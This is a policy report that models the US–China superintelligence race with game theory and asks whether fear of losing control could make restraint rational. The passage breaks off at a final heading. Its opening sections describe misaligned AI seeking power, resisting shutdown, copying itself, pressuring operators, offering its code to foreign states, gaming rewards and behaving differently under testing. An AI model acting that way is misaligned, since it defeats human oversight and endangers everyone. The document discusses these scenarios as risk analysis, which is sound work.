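# Fear of Uncontrollable AI as a Restraint on the US–China Race

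## Why a race to superintelligence might have no winner

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and executives describe the two countries as running a race. The end point of that race is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, including scientific research and military planning. Some scholars argue that the first state to build it might be unable to control it, and would then fall along with its rival. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, because they would not expect to keep what they won. How far this fear could restrain the two governments depends on how strong it is and on what each knows about the other's fear.

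### Superintelligence and misalignment

Superintelligence is still theoretical. Researchers usually place it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The step could be short. AI agents already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems, and if they took over the research as well, each generation could design a better successor faster than any human team could, a feedback loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics doubt that it would transform economies so quickly, since even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047; many now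 expect AGI within a decade.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders did not intend. This can happen because the builders specify the goal badly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, trainers reward a system for behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Misalignment can also happen when training seems to go well, because many different goals would produce the same good behavior in training, and trainers mostly cannot see why a system behaves as it does. An unintended goal might become apparent only after release, in conditions that training never covered. Rendall and colleagues point out that testing may not reveal the problem, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior.

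A misaligned system could be dangerous without hating anyone. A very capable system would have reason to seek power and resources and to avoid being switched off, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade its operators to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. The researcher Lukas Gloor has suggested that it could also send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

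If any of this worked, the result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Forty percent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Both judgments predate the rule-breaking by AI agents that investigators documented in 2026.

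### The prize and the danger

Many who urge a race expect the first state to build superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the clearest statement of this view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that those with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without. President Trump has made a similar claim: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of 2025 begins with a race for global dominance in AI. But Aschenbrenner had in mind a decisive military advantage from a particular kind of system, while the Action Plan concerns AI in general and promises prosperity along with security. A government can want to lead in AI, as governments have wanted to lead in many industries, without expecting the leader to gain lasting dominance over other states.

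Katzke and Futerman argue that the first superintelligence could bring that kind of dominance only if two conditions hold. Its military capabilities must arrive in a jump, because a rival could keep pace with gradual gains, or see what was coming and intervene. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten retaliation. Both conditions are open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear forces could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, being first may not bring a decisive advantage.

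Katzke and Futerman grant the conditions for the sake of argument but conclude that they count against racing. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power could also overwhelm those of the country that built it if that country lost control. Having built the system would not protect the state, since a misaligned system by definition has goals other than its builder's. If anything, the builder would be in more danger, because its engineers could shut the system down and its data centers house it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an escaped superintelligence might take the top place itself. This report calls the view that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat even the state that built it the "self-defeat belief."

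The argument so far concerns how bad a loss of control would be, but Katzke and Futerman also think the winner-take-all assumption makes one more likely. A jump in capabilities large enough to bring dominance would leave engineers very little time, and methods that control one system may fail on a system many times more capable. A race also draws people and money away from control research. However, they take no position on the overall probability, so a leader could accept everything they write about severity and still think the chance of disaster is small. Their critique also does not apply to a leader who never expected a decisive advantage, since someone who regards AI as a very useful general technology has little reason to fear that it will defeat the army.

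### Two kinds of game

If two rival states seeking superintelligence are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Two gas stations at the same crossroads are often in this position. Each does better by cutting its price, either to take the other's customers or to keep its own. Both end up selling cheaply, though both would earn more at the old price. A promise to hold the price would not help much, because each owner would gain by breaking it.

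In a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side instead does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to race or to hold back. For example, two families whose children are close friends might both prefer that no eleven-year-old had a smartphone. Each is happy to hold out as long as the other does, but once one child has a phone, the other child is left out and the second family gives in. Neither family wants to be the only one to buy a phone, so each has some reason to trust the other's promise not to.

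If the US and China each expect the first to build superintelligence to dominate the world, and neither fears losing control of it, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a reason to race whatever the other does, because racing would bring dominance if its rival holds back and is the only defense if its rival races. A country that believes strongly enough that it would lose control of its own superintelligence has no reason to race when its rival holds back, since it would probably be building a system that would overpower it. But it still has a reason to race if its rival does, as long as the rival has some chance of controlling its own system and dominating everyone else.

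Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma based on three dangers: losing control of the system, a rival attacking before the project is finished, and whoever controls the system seizing power at home. Whether the fear of losing control could support that conclusion on its own depends on how the odds of disaster compare with the value of winning.

Even in a coordination game, the two sides may not reach the better outcome, mutual restraint. A mutual race is just as stable, because a government that fears superintelligence will still build it if it expects its rival to.

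### The chain of four links

For fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence to turn the race into mutual restraint, four things must be true together:

1. Leaders in one capital hold the self-defeat belief.
2. Leaders in the other capital hold it too.
3. Each side knows that the other holds it.
4. The belief outweighs the prize in the decisions of both.

The first two links concern the people who make the decisions. A belief common among scientists or AI company staff matters only to the extent that it reaches a president, a general secretary or their advisers. Both governments also need to be afraid. If one is afraid but the other still sees a prize to win, the first faces a rival that will race, and in a coordination game that gives it reason to race too.

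For this fear to restrain both governments, each must also know that the other shares it. Otherwise, both could hold the fear and still prepare for an opponent who doesn't. Strictly, this requires common knowledge, meaning that both sides know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Governments act on less than that, but they need some confidence, and private beliefs are hard to observe from abroad. They also have a motive to fake the fear, because a government that wanted its rival to slow down could profess to fear superintelligence and keep building.

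The last step in the argument, from believing in the danger to deciding not to build, does not always follow. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that sees a real chance of losing control but builds anyway, because its leaders think their rival may otherwise get there first and judge that outcome to be worse.

### Four things officials may mean by losing control

An official who warns of losing control of AI may be thinking of criminals or terrorists using dangerous tools, in which case the wrong people control the AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, touched on this worry before the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he described law enforcement tools against harmful uses and opposed new international structures that could constrain innovation.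 These positions are consistent, because a government can guard its models and police their users while racing as fast as before, and it may want better AI to help with the policing.

A government might also fear losing control of firms or information. In the extreme case, the company or project leader in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. In a milder case, AI-made propaganda spreads faster than the authorities can answer it. A ruler may take either threat very seriously, but the obvious response is more state control over companies and networks, and a government that has taken over its AI laboratories can use them to race harder.

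Control may also fail in a single incident, in which an AI system evades its operator, does something forbidden and perhaps damages someone else's computers. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among their evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The loss of control in such a case is real but limited if the operator can stop the system, repair the fault and keep the benefits of the technology. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Such a channel can make the race less dangerous without slowing it. The incidents themselves may have a larger effect if they persuade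 leaders that something worse could follow.

A race to superintelligence might have no winner because the superintelligence could defeat whoever builds it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar warning when he wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). After such a defeat, nobody would be able to repair the fault, and the country that won the race would gain nothing. The danger also crosses borders, so a government would have to fear its rival's failure as much as its own, and no amount of policing at home would protect it.

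Only the fear that the winner would lose control of its own superintelligence can fully turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Misuse, unruly companies and isolated incidents may reduce the benefits of AI or require safeguards, but winning would still be worthwhile. A leader's alarm about AI is therefore weak evidence that the leader fears losing control, unless the context shows what the alarm is about.

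### "Super Intelligence" as an American name for all AI

The term "superintelligence" has been more ambiguous in American official texts since the fall of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order uses the existing federal legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, including a spam filter. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, calls the immediate change linguistic because the new name covers the same systems as the old one.

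The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents keep their wording, as Wiley Rein explains. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI, so its meaning may change again.

Usage is still uneven. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on State Department and Department of Energy pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new one for systems at or near real superintelligence. Six days before Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. Spelling can help distinguish the two meanings, since the industry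 usually writes one word and the order uses two capitalized words, but press accounts of the order mix the forms.

The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, shows how the term could be misread. It includes the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The rest of the page suggests that "Super Intelligence" is a new name for AI. It promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem", much as the 2025 Action Plan did for AI, and lists 2025 orders on data centers and technology exports under the new name. But a foreign analyst who took the term in its older sense would think that Washington had announced a national project to build a machine beyond human ability.

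The term "super intelligence" needs the same careful reading in diplomacy. By the White House's account, China also agreed to use it, and the two governments' "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general. The title doesn't show that either side fears being defeated by its own creation. On December 4, 2026, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" and needed a little care, but the remark doesn't show whether he was thinking of criminals, companies, a runaway agent or a machine that could defeat the United States.

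## How strong the fear must be to change the race

A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence must still weigh that fear against what it could gain by building one first. Researchers have used game theory to quantify this tradeoff. Their numbers are invented, because nobody knows how much a government values dominance or avoiding catastrophe, but the models show which quantities matter and how much a frightened government would still need to trust its rival. The simplest models assume that the two countries are equally strong and equally afraid, which may not be true of the United States and China.

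### The first model of an AI race

The later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, and a disaster at 0.

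In a model race between two teams, each team's ability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each thinks the other's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, both take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. When the more hostile teams learn their abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to skip precautions.

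In this model, fearing disaster more has the same effect as hating the rival less, because only the ratio between the loss from disaster and the loss from the rival winning matters. But the teams choose safety on a continuous scale, and the model has only one equilibrium. Later researchers gave each side only two options to find out when mutual restraint and mutual racing could both be stable.

### RAND's two games

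Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, let each country either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build it. Holding back therefore means going carefully, and a careful country may still come first. The game has four quantities:

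- A is what the first country to build AGI receives.
- B is what the other country receives as the technology spreads.
- c is the cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country holding back beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half.

If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its gain from doing so, before counting the cost, is

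g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Then g is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. When c is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each cell:

| c = 1 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **US accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the US gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If China accelerates, the US gets 5 by accelerating and 3.4 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

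Now suppose that both countries fear the consequences more, and c is 3:

| c = 3 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **US accelerates** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the US now prefers to hold back too, because a payoff of 6 is more than 4.6. If China accelerates, the US still prefers to accelerate, because 3 is more than 1.4. The race has become a coordination game. This happens only when c is greater than g, so the fear must exceed 1.6 to remove the prisoner's dilemma.

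Abraham and colleagues include AI misuse and war between great powers in c along with uncontrolled AI, so a government could have a high c without holding the self-defeat belief. Also, c measures only the danger that acceleration adds. A leader who thought superintelligence would escape control at any speed would see little extra danger in hurrying, but would want an agreement not to build it at all.

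### How much trust a frightened government needs

Once the race is a coordination game, each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call that probability q. Accelerating gains a country g whatever its rival does, since it improves the country's odds of being first by the same amount in either case. It brings on the shared cost c only if the rival was holding back, because a rival that accelerates has already brought it on. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q × c is greater than g, or

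q > g/c.

Abraham and colleagues do not take this step, so the figures here are this report's own calculations from RAND's payoffs. When c is 3, each government must be at least 53 percent sure that the other will hold back before it holds back itself. When c is 5, it must be 32 percent sure, and when c is 16, only 10 percent. The prisoner's dilemma ends when c equals g, and at that point the government would have to be certain. A fear just strong enough to end the prisoner's dilemma is therefore far too weak to stop the race in practice.

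Katzke and Futerman reach the same general conclusion without a formula. They argue that the more valuable mutual restraint is relative to a mutual race, the less sure each side must be that the other will cooperate, and infer that an agreement could work even if its inspectors were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoff table mistakenly gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. If those two numbers are swapped, the table is a trust dilemma in which each side needs to be only 11 percent sure that the other will hold back.

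However, no value of c in RAND's model makes restraint wise against a rival that is certain to race. When c is 16, a country facing such a rival gets −10 if it races and −11.6 if it holds back. Both results are terrible, but the catastrophe does the same harm in each, and racing at least improves the country's odds of being first. As fear grows, a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back, but it always needs some.

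*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this cancellation with two countries that are close to launching AGI. Each compares launching first with letting the other do so. Suppose that aligned AGI adds 5 to the winner's payoff and nothing to the loser's, launching subtracts 1, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 10 from each country's payoff. The expected payoff is −3.5 for launching first and −5 for being second, so a country that expects its rival to launch will try to launch first.

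Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that greater danger enlarges it. If the harm from the catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the prize would have to be worth 102 instead of 12 for launching to make sense on its own merits. Yet either country would still launch to preempt the other for any prize worth more than 2.

Tan explains that this result differs from RAND's because RAND's game describes the decision before a race starts, while the new one describes a race already under way. The two results are compatible. A country in Tan's game expects its rival to launch, which corresponds to a q of zero in RAND's game, and at that value the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in RAND's game either. If both countries in the example could wait, each would get 0 instead of −3.5. The practical danger is that governments might become afraid only after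 each had stopped believing that the other could wait.

### The chance of doom

RAND's c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A model that circulated online in August 2026 separates the two, and in it restraint means not building superintelligence at all. If neither country builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one builds it, the system is misaligned with probability p, and everyone gets the doom payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets the winning payoff W and its rival gets −W. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and the first system finished has the same probability p of being misaligned and causing doom.

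When the rival holds back, a country that builds can expect (1 − p)W from winning, less p|D| for the risk of doom, where |D| is the size of the loss. Restraint is better when this sum is below zero, which happens when

p > W/(W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to exceed 50 percent before a mutual pause serves a leader's own interests. If doom is nine times as bad, the chance has to exceed 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. A leader can therefore think superintelligence would probably turn out well and still have a selfish reason to join a mutual pause.

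The payoff for losing the race does not appear in this formula. However terrible it would be for the other side to win, that prospect cannot by itself turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does not lose when neither side builds. But it does affect how much trust is needed. With the payoffs above, the same reasoning as before gives a required trust of (1 − p)W divided by p|D|, which yields these figures:

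| Chance of doom | Trust needed if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if doom is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No amount is enough | 49% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

If losing would instead be twice as bad as winning is good, and there is a 20 percent chance of doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the required trust rises from 44 to 55 percent. A government that dreads its rival's victory can still be in a coordination game, but it needs more assurance that the rival will hold back.

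Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which the required trust is higher still. The US believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US does not. American leaders care above all about the survival of the state, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. They therefore build, because the risk from building is lower than the risk from holding back. With a 10 percent fear of losing control, the US would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. The required trust depends heavily on whether leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control.

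The threshold formula also assumes that both countries have the same chance of failure and that a pause leaves each as well off as before. A government facing economic decline or a growing military disadvantage might not value the status quo so highly. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. It assumes the first superintelligence either defeats any later one or prevents anyone from building it, so a misaligned system that comes second can do no harm.

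### When restraint pays even against a racing rival

If the losing country's misaligned AI could also cause doom, two projects would be more dangerous than one. A country could then make itself safer by staying out, even while its rival raced on. Suppose that the two projects fail independently, that any misaligned superintelligence would destroy both countries, and that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Once each project's chance of doom passes 11 percent, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other. The threshold rises to 22 percent if a misaligned system that came second would cause doom only half the time.

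These figures would be higher if the failures were linked. Two laboratories using similar methods might make the same mistake, and then a second project would add little danger. The figures would also be higher if the winner could stop the loser's system. People who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world generally assume it could. That assumption makes the race more attractive and removes a reason for the second country to stay out.

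RAND's model gives a similar result if its rules about c change. As it stands, both countries suffer c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. Suppose instead that they suffered it only when the reckless one won. In the earlier example, a country holding back against a racing rival would then have a 30 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe by winning, and it would hold back once c exceeded 5.3. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that pausing is wise against a racing rival if the harm is great enough, in a model where a country that pauses for safety can still win. Abraham and colleagues mention that the danger may be greater if both countries accelerate than if one does. If the second country's acceleration added more than 1.6 to c, that country would do better to hold back.

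A sufficiently frightened government has reason to hold back alone, even against a racing rival, if its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. Otherwise, fear never justifies holding back while the rival races, and only an agreement or some other source of confidence that the rival will also hold back can stop the race.

### A race that lasts for years

Governments revise their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues add a version played in rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and AI brings in ordinary profits until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these profits can outweigh the distant catastrophe. For example, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, c is 3, and both countries have to keep the pace they first choose. Mutual restraint is then stable only if a country that accelerates alone earns less than about 0.16 extra per round. New customers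 or military contracts might easily be worth more than that.

Restraint is easier if the countries can react to each other. If they agree to hold back, and any acceleration would make both race permanently, a country that cheats gets a head start for only one round but takes on the full risk of catastrophe. With the same 10 percent chance and equal interim returns from every choice, restraint is stable if c exceeds 0.16, compared with 1.6 when the game is played only once. This requires each country to be able to detect cheating within a round. Repeated play also helps less as AGI gets closer, because a cheater that is likely to win in the current round has little to fear from punishment in the next.

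Repeating the game does not help in every model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeating it worsens the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

### Does a decisive prize make control harder?

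RAND's model sets the prize and the danger separately, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the two may depend on each other. This link is central to Katzke and Futerman's argument that the sudden jump in capabilities that would make the prize decisive would also make the system harder to control. The jump would have to be very large, because the system would need to overcome every other advanced AI system of its time and any coalition of the world's armed forces. To be militarily decisive, it would also need to pursue goals autonomously, which would make it dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong.

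If this is right, anyone who believes in the decisive prize should also expect greater danger. But that does not guarantee more restraint, because the required trust depends on the ratio of g to c. If the prize and the danger both double, the ratio stays the same, and so does the required trust. A jump could also make a small head start decisive, so that a country that held back would have almost no chance of winning. In the earlier example, reducing x from 0.3 to 0 raises g from 1.6 to 4, so a fear of 3 would no longer be enough to create a coordination game. If the gap between winning and losing also doubled, from 8 to 16, g would be 8, and c would have to be greater than 8.

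A severe enough danger could raise c above 8. If losing control meant losing the entire state, and leaders valued the state at 100 on the same scale, c would exceed 8 if racing raised the chance of that loss by more than 8 percentage points. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to a leader who already holds the self-defeat belief and thinks the danger is more than remote.

A country might also gain dominance with less danger of losing control of its AI. If it pulled ahead gradually over many years, without a sudden jump in capability, it would have more time to learn how to control its systems. Katzke and Futerman expect that rivals would intervene before it became dominant, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and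 it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless.

Even a sudden jump might leave room for safety if one country had a large lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's abilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, because it can slow down and stay ahead. AI that sped up research on capabilities might also speed up research on control. But the leading country would need to be well ahead before the dangerous stage, and would have to know that it was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government unsure of its lead might not dare to slow down for safety.

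If several countries and companies had AI systems of similar strength, a misaligned one might do great damage even though its owner had no prospect of dominance. Fear would have its best chance of restraining governments in this case, because the gain from racing would be small and even a second-place system could be dangerous. However, slow progress would give engineers time to find and correct faults, so leaders might have less reason to be afraid.

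## When fear fails to restrain a state

The calculations so far assume that both governments fear superintelligence equally. Real governments may not, and even if both are afraid, each may still conclude that building it is safer.

### When only one side is afraid

In the RAND example, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating, so it races whatever its rival does unless it puts the shared cost of acceleration higher than that. Suppose that American leaders put the cost at 3 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. With the American payoff first in each cell, the game becomes:

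| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 6.6 |
| **US accelerates** | 4.6, 3.4 | 3, 5 |

China gets 6.6 instead of 6 by accelerating if the US holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if the US accelerates. American leaders would most like both countries to hold back, but they can see that China will accelerate. The US would then get 3 by accelerating and 1.4 by holding back, so it accelerates too. The US gets 3 and China gets 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

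A more frightened US would do the same, because in this game the catastrophe harms the US just as much if it stays out of the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike and leave differing perceptions to future work, but this result follows directly from their payoffs.

In practice, American leaders could only guess what Chinese leaders fear. If the Americans put the cost at 3, they will hold back only if they are at least 53 percent sure that China will too, and China will do so only if its own leaders put the cost above 1.6. An American government that saw only an even chance that China was frightened enough would therefore race, even if China was in fact just as frightened.

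The frightened country could try to persuade its rival that the danger is real, since raising China's estimate from 1 to anything above 1.6 would create a coordination game. Or the US could offer China a trade concession. China gives up only 0.6 by holding back alongside the US, so a concession worth 1 would leave it with 7, more than the 6.6 it could get by breaking the deal. The US would keep 5, which is better than the 3 it gets from a mutual race. The two would still have to trust each other, and a government that expects a reward for restraint has a reason to look unafraid.

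### When one country is ahead

The two countries in RAND's analysis are equally strong, but Roussel and colleagues let one of them lead. In their model, each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. If a pausing country wins, its system is certain to be safe, but the extra precautions make it slower and less likely to win. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys, including findings that 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale.

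Four other quantities matter:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. It is zero when they are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both countries pay. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.
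- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the country with the advantage in capability or speed almost always wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas, one of the two countries always builds it, so σ measures how much luck decides which country does.

Let r be the chance that the rival wins when both countries make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ, which represents the boost in speed from racing. A country pauses alongside a pausing rival if

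C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))r − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)r − 1.

Each formula gives one threshold for the leader and one for the laggard. The laggard's thresholds are higher because its rival is more likely to win, which gives the laggard more to gain from speeding up. When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the right-hand sides become 5.18r − 1 and 19.73r − 1. At parity, r is 0.5 for both countries. With a gap of 0.2, r is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard.

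| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either country at parity | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

At parity, both countries race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call "Trust", each country pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will. When C is 3, each must think the other is at least 48 percent likely to pause, and when C is 6, at least 13 percent. Above 8.9, in "Safe Harmony", both pause regardless. That threshold is so high because a country that races has an 82 percent chance of beating an equal that pauses.

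A gap of 0.2 makes a fourth world possible, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. This happens when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is willing to pause because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning, and pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6. The laggard accepts the danger of racing alone because doing so raises its chance of winning to 38 percent, from only 12 percent if both pause.

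Below 1.4 both countries race. Above 3.6 both pause, and the laggard can rely on the leader because the leader would pause in any case. So a gap raises the threshold for any mutual pause from 1.6 to 3.6, but lowers the threshold for a pause that needs no trust from 8.9 to 3.6. This assumes that each country knows how far ahead or behind it is, and that the laggard knows what the leader fears.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Restraint is also easier when luck matters more in the race, because extra speed then does less to help a state win. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

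Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium, but a "pause" in their model is a slow, safe race that someone still wins. A laggard that agrees to such a pause in a winner-take-all contest accepts an 88 percent chance of subordination. Suppose instead that the countries agree that nobody builds superintelligence, that each values this agreement at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, and that a country breaking it would win unopposed. Both would then keep to it if C were above 2.3, whatever the gap. The laggard would be easier to persuade than in the original model, and the leader would be harder to persuade because the leader would be giving up a contest it expected to win.

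The model also treats C as an objective cost that is the same for both countries. Roussel and colleagues recognize that governments act on their perceptions and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas still show what one-sided fear would do. At parity, a country that estimates C at 3 will still race if its rival estimates it at 1. It would pause alone only if it estimated C to be above 8.9. Pausing alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, while reducing the country's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. A country with a lead of 0.2 would pause alone if it estimated C to be above 1.4, but one trailing by 0.2 would do so only above 16.4. One-sided fear is therefore much more likely to restrain a country that is ahead, and knows it, than one that is level or behind.

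### Trusting one's own engineers

A government can believe that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat its builder and still race, if it thinks its rival is the one likely to build a misaligned system. It can hold both views because the first is about what would happen after a failure and the second is about whose engineers would fail.

Suppose, in the earlier model where restraint means not building at all, that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Suppose also that American leaders think an American superintelligence would have a 2 percent chance of escaping control and a Chinese one a 20 percent chance. They would build even if China held back, because 2 percent is below the 10 percent threshold for restraint. If China did build, racing would improve the American payoff by 1.7, compared with about 1.0 if they thought the Chinese system was as safe as their own. Their fear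 of uncontrolled AI would then give them more reason to race. Chinese leaders might likewise think their own system would be safer, and then each country would race to keep the other from winning with a more dangerous one.

Distrust of other developers has some basis. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Confidence in one's own program is harder to justify, since a system that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AGI would make governments complacent about what came next. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which states treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet.

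They also point to the "unilateralist's curse." When several actors judge separately whether something is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose superintelligence is unsafe to build and each government has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 36 percent with two governments and 67 percent with five. A government that is much more confident of safety than the others should therefore suspect that it is mistaken, although leaders who are proud of their engineers may not accept this.

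Safety research can make a race both less deadly and more attractive. If one country really did have better controls, it could give them to its rival. In the example, cutting the Chinese risk from 20 to 2 percent would make losing the race less than half as bad for the US, because China's victory would be much less likely to end in doom. But it would also remove China's selfish reason to join a mutual pause, since 2 percent is below the threshold for China too.

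### A lead as time for safety

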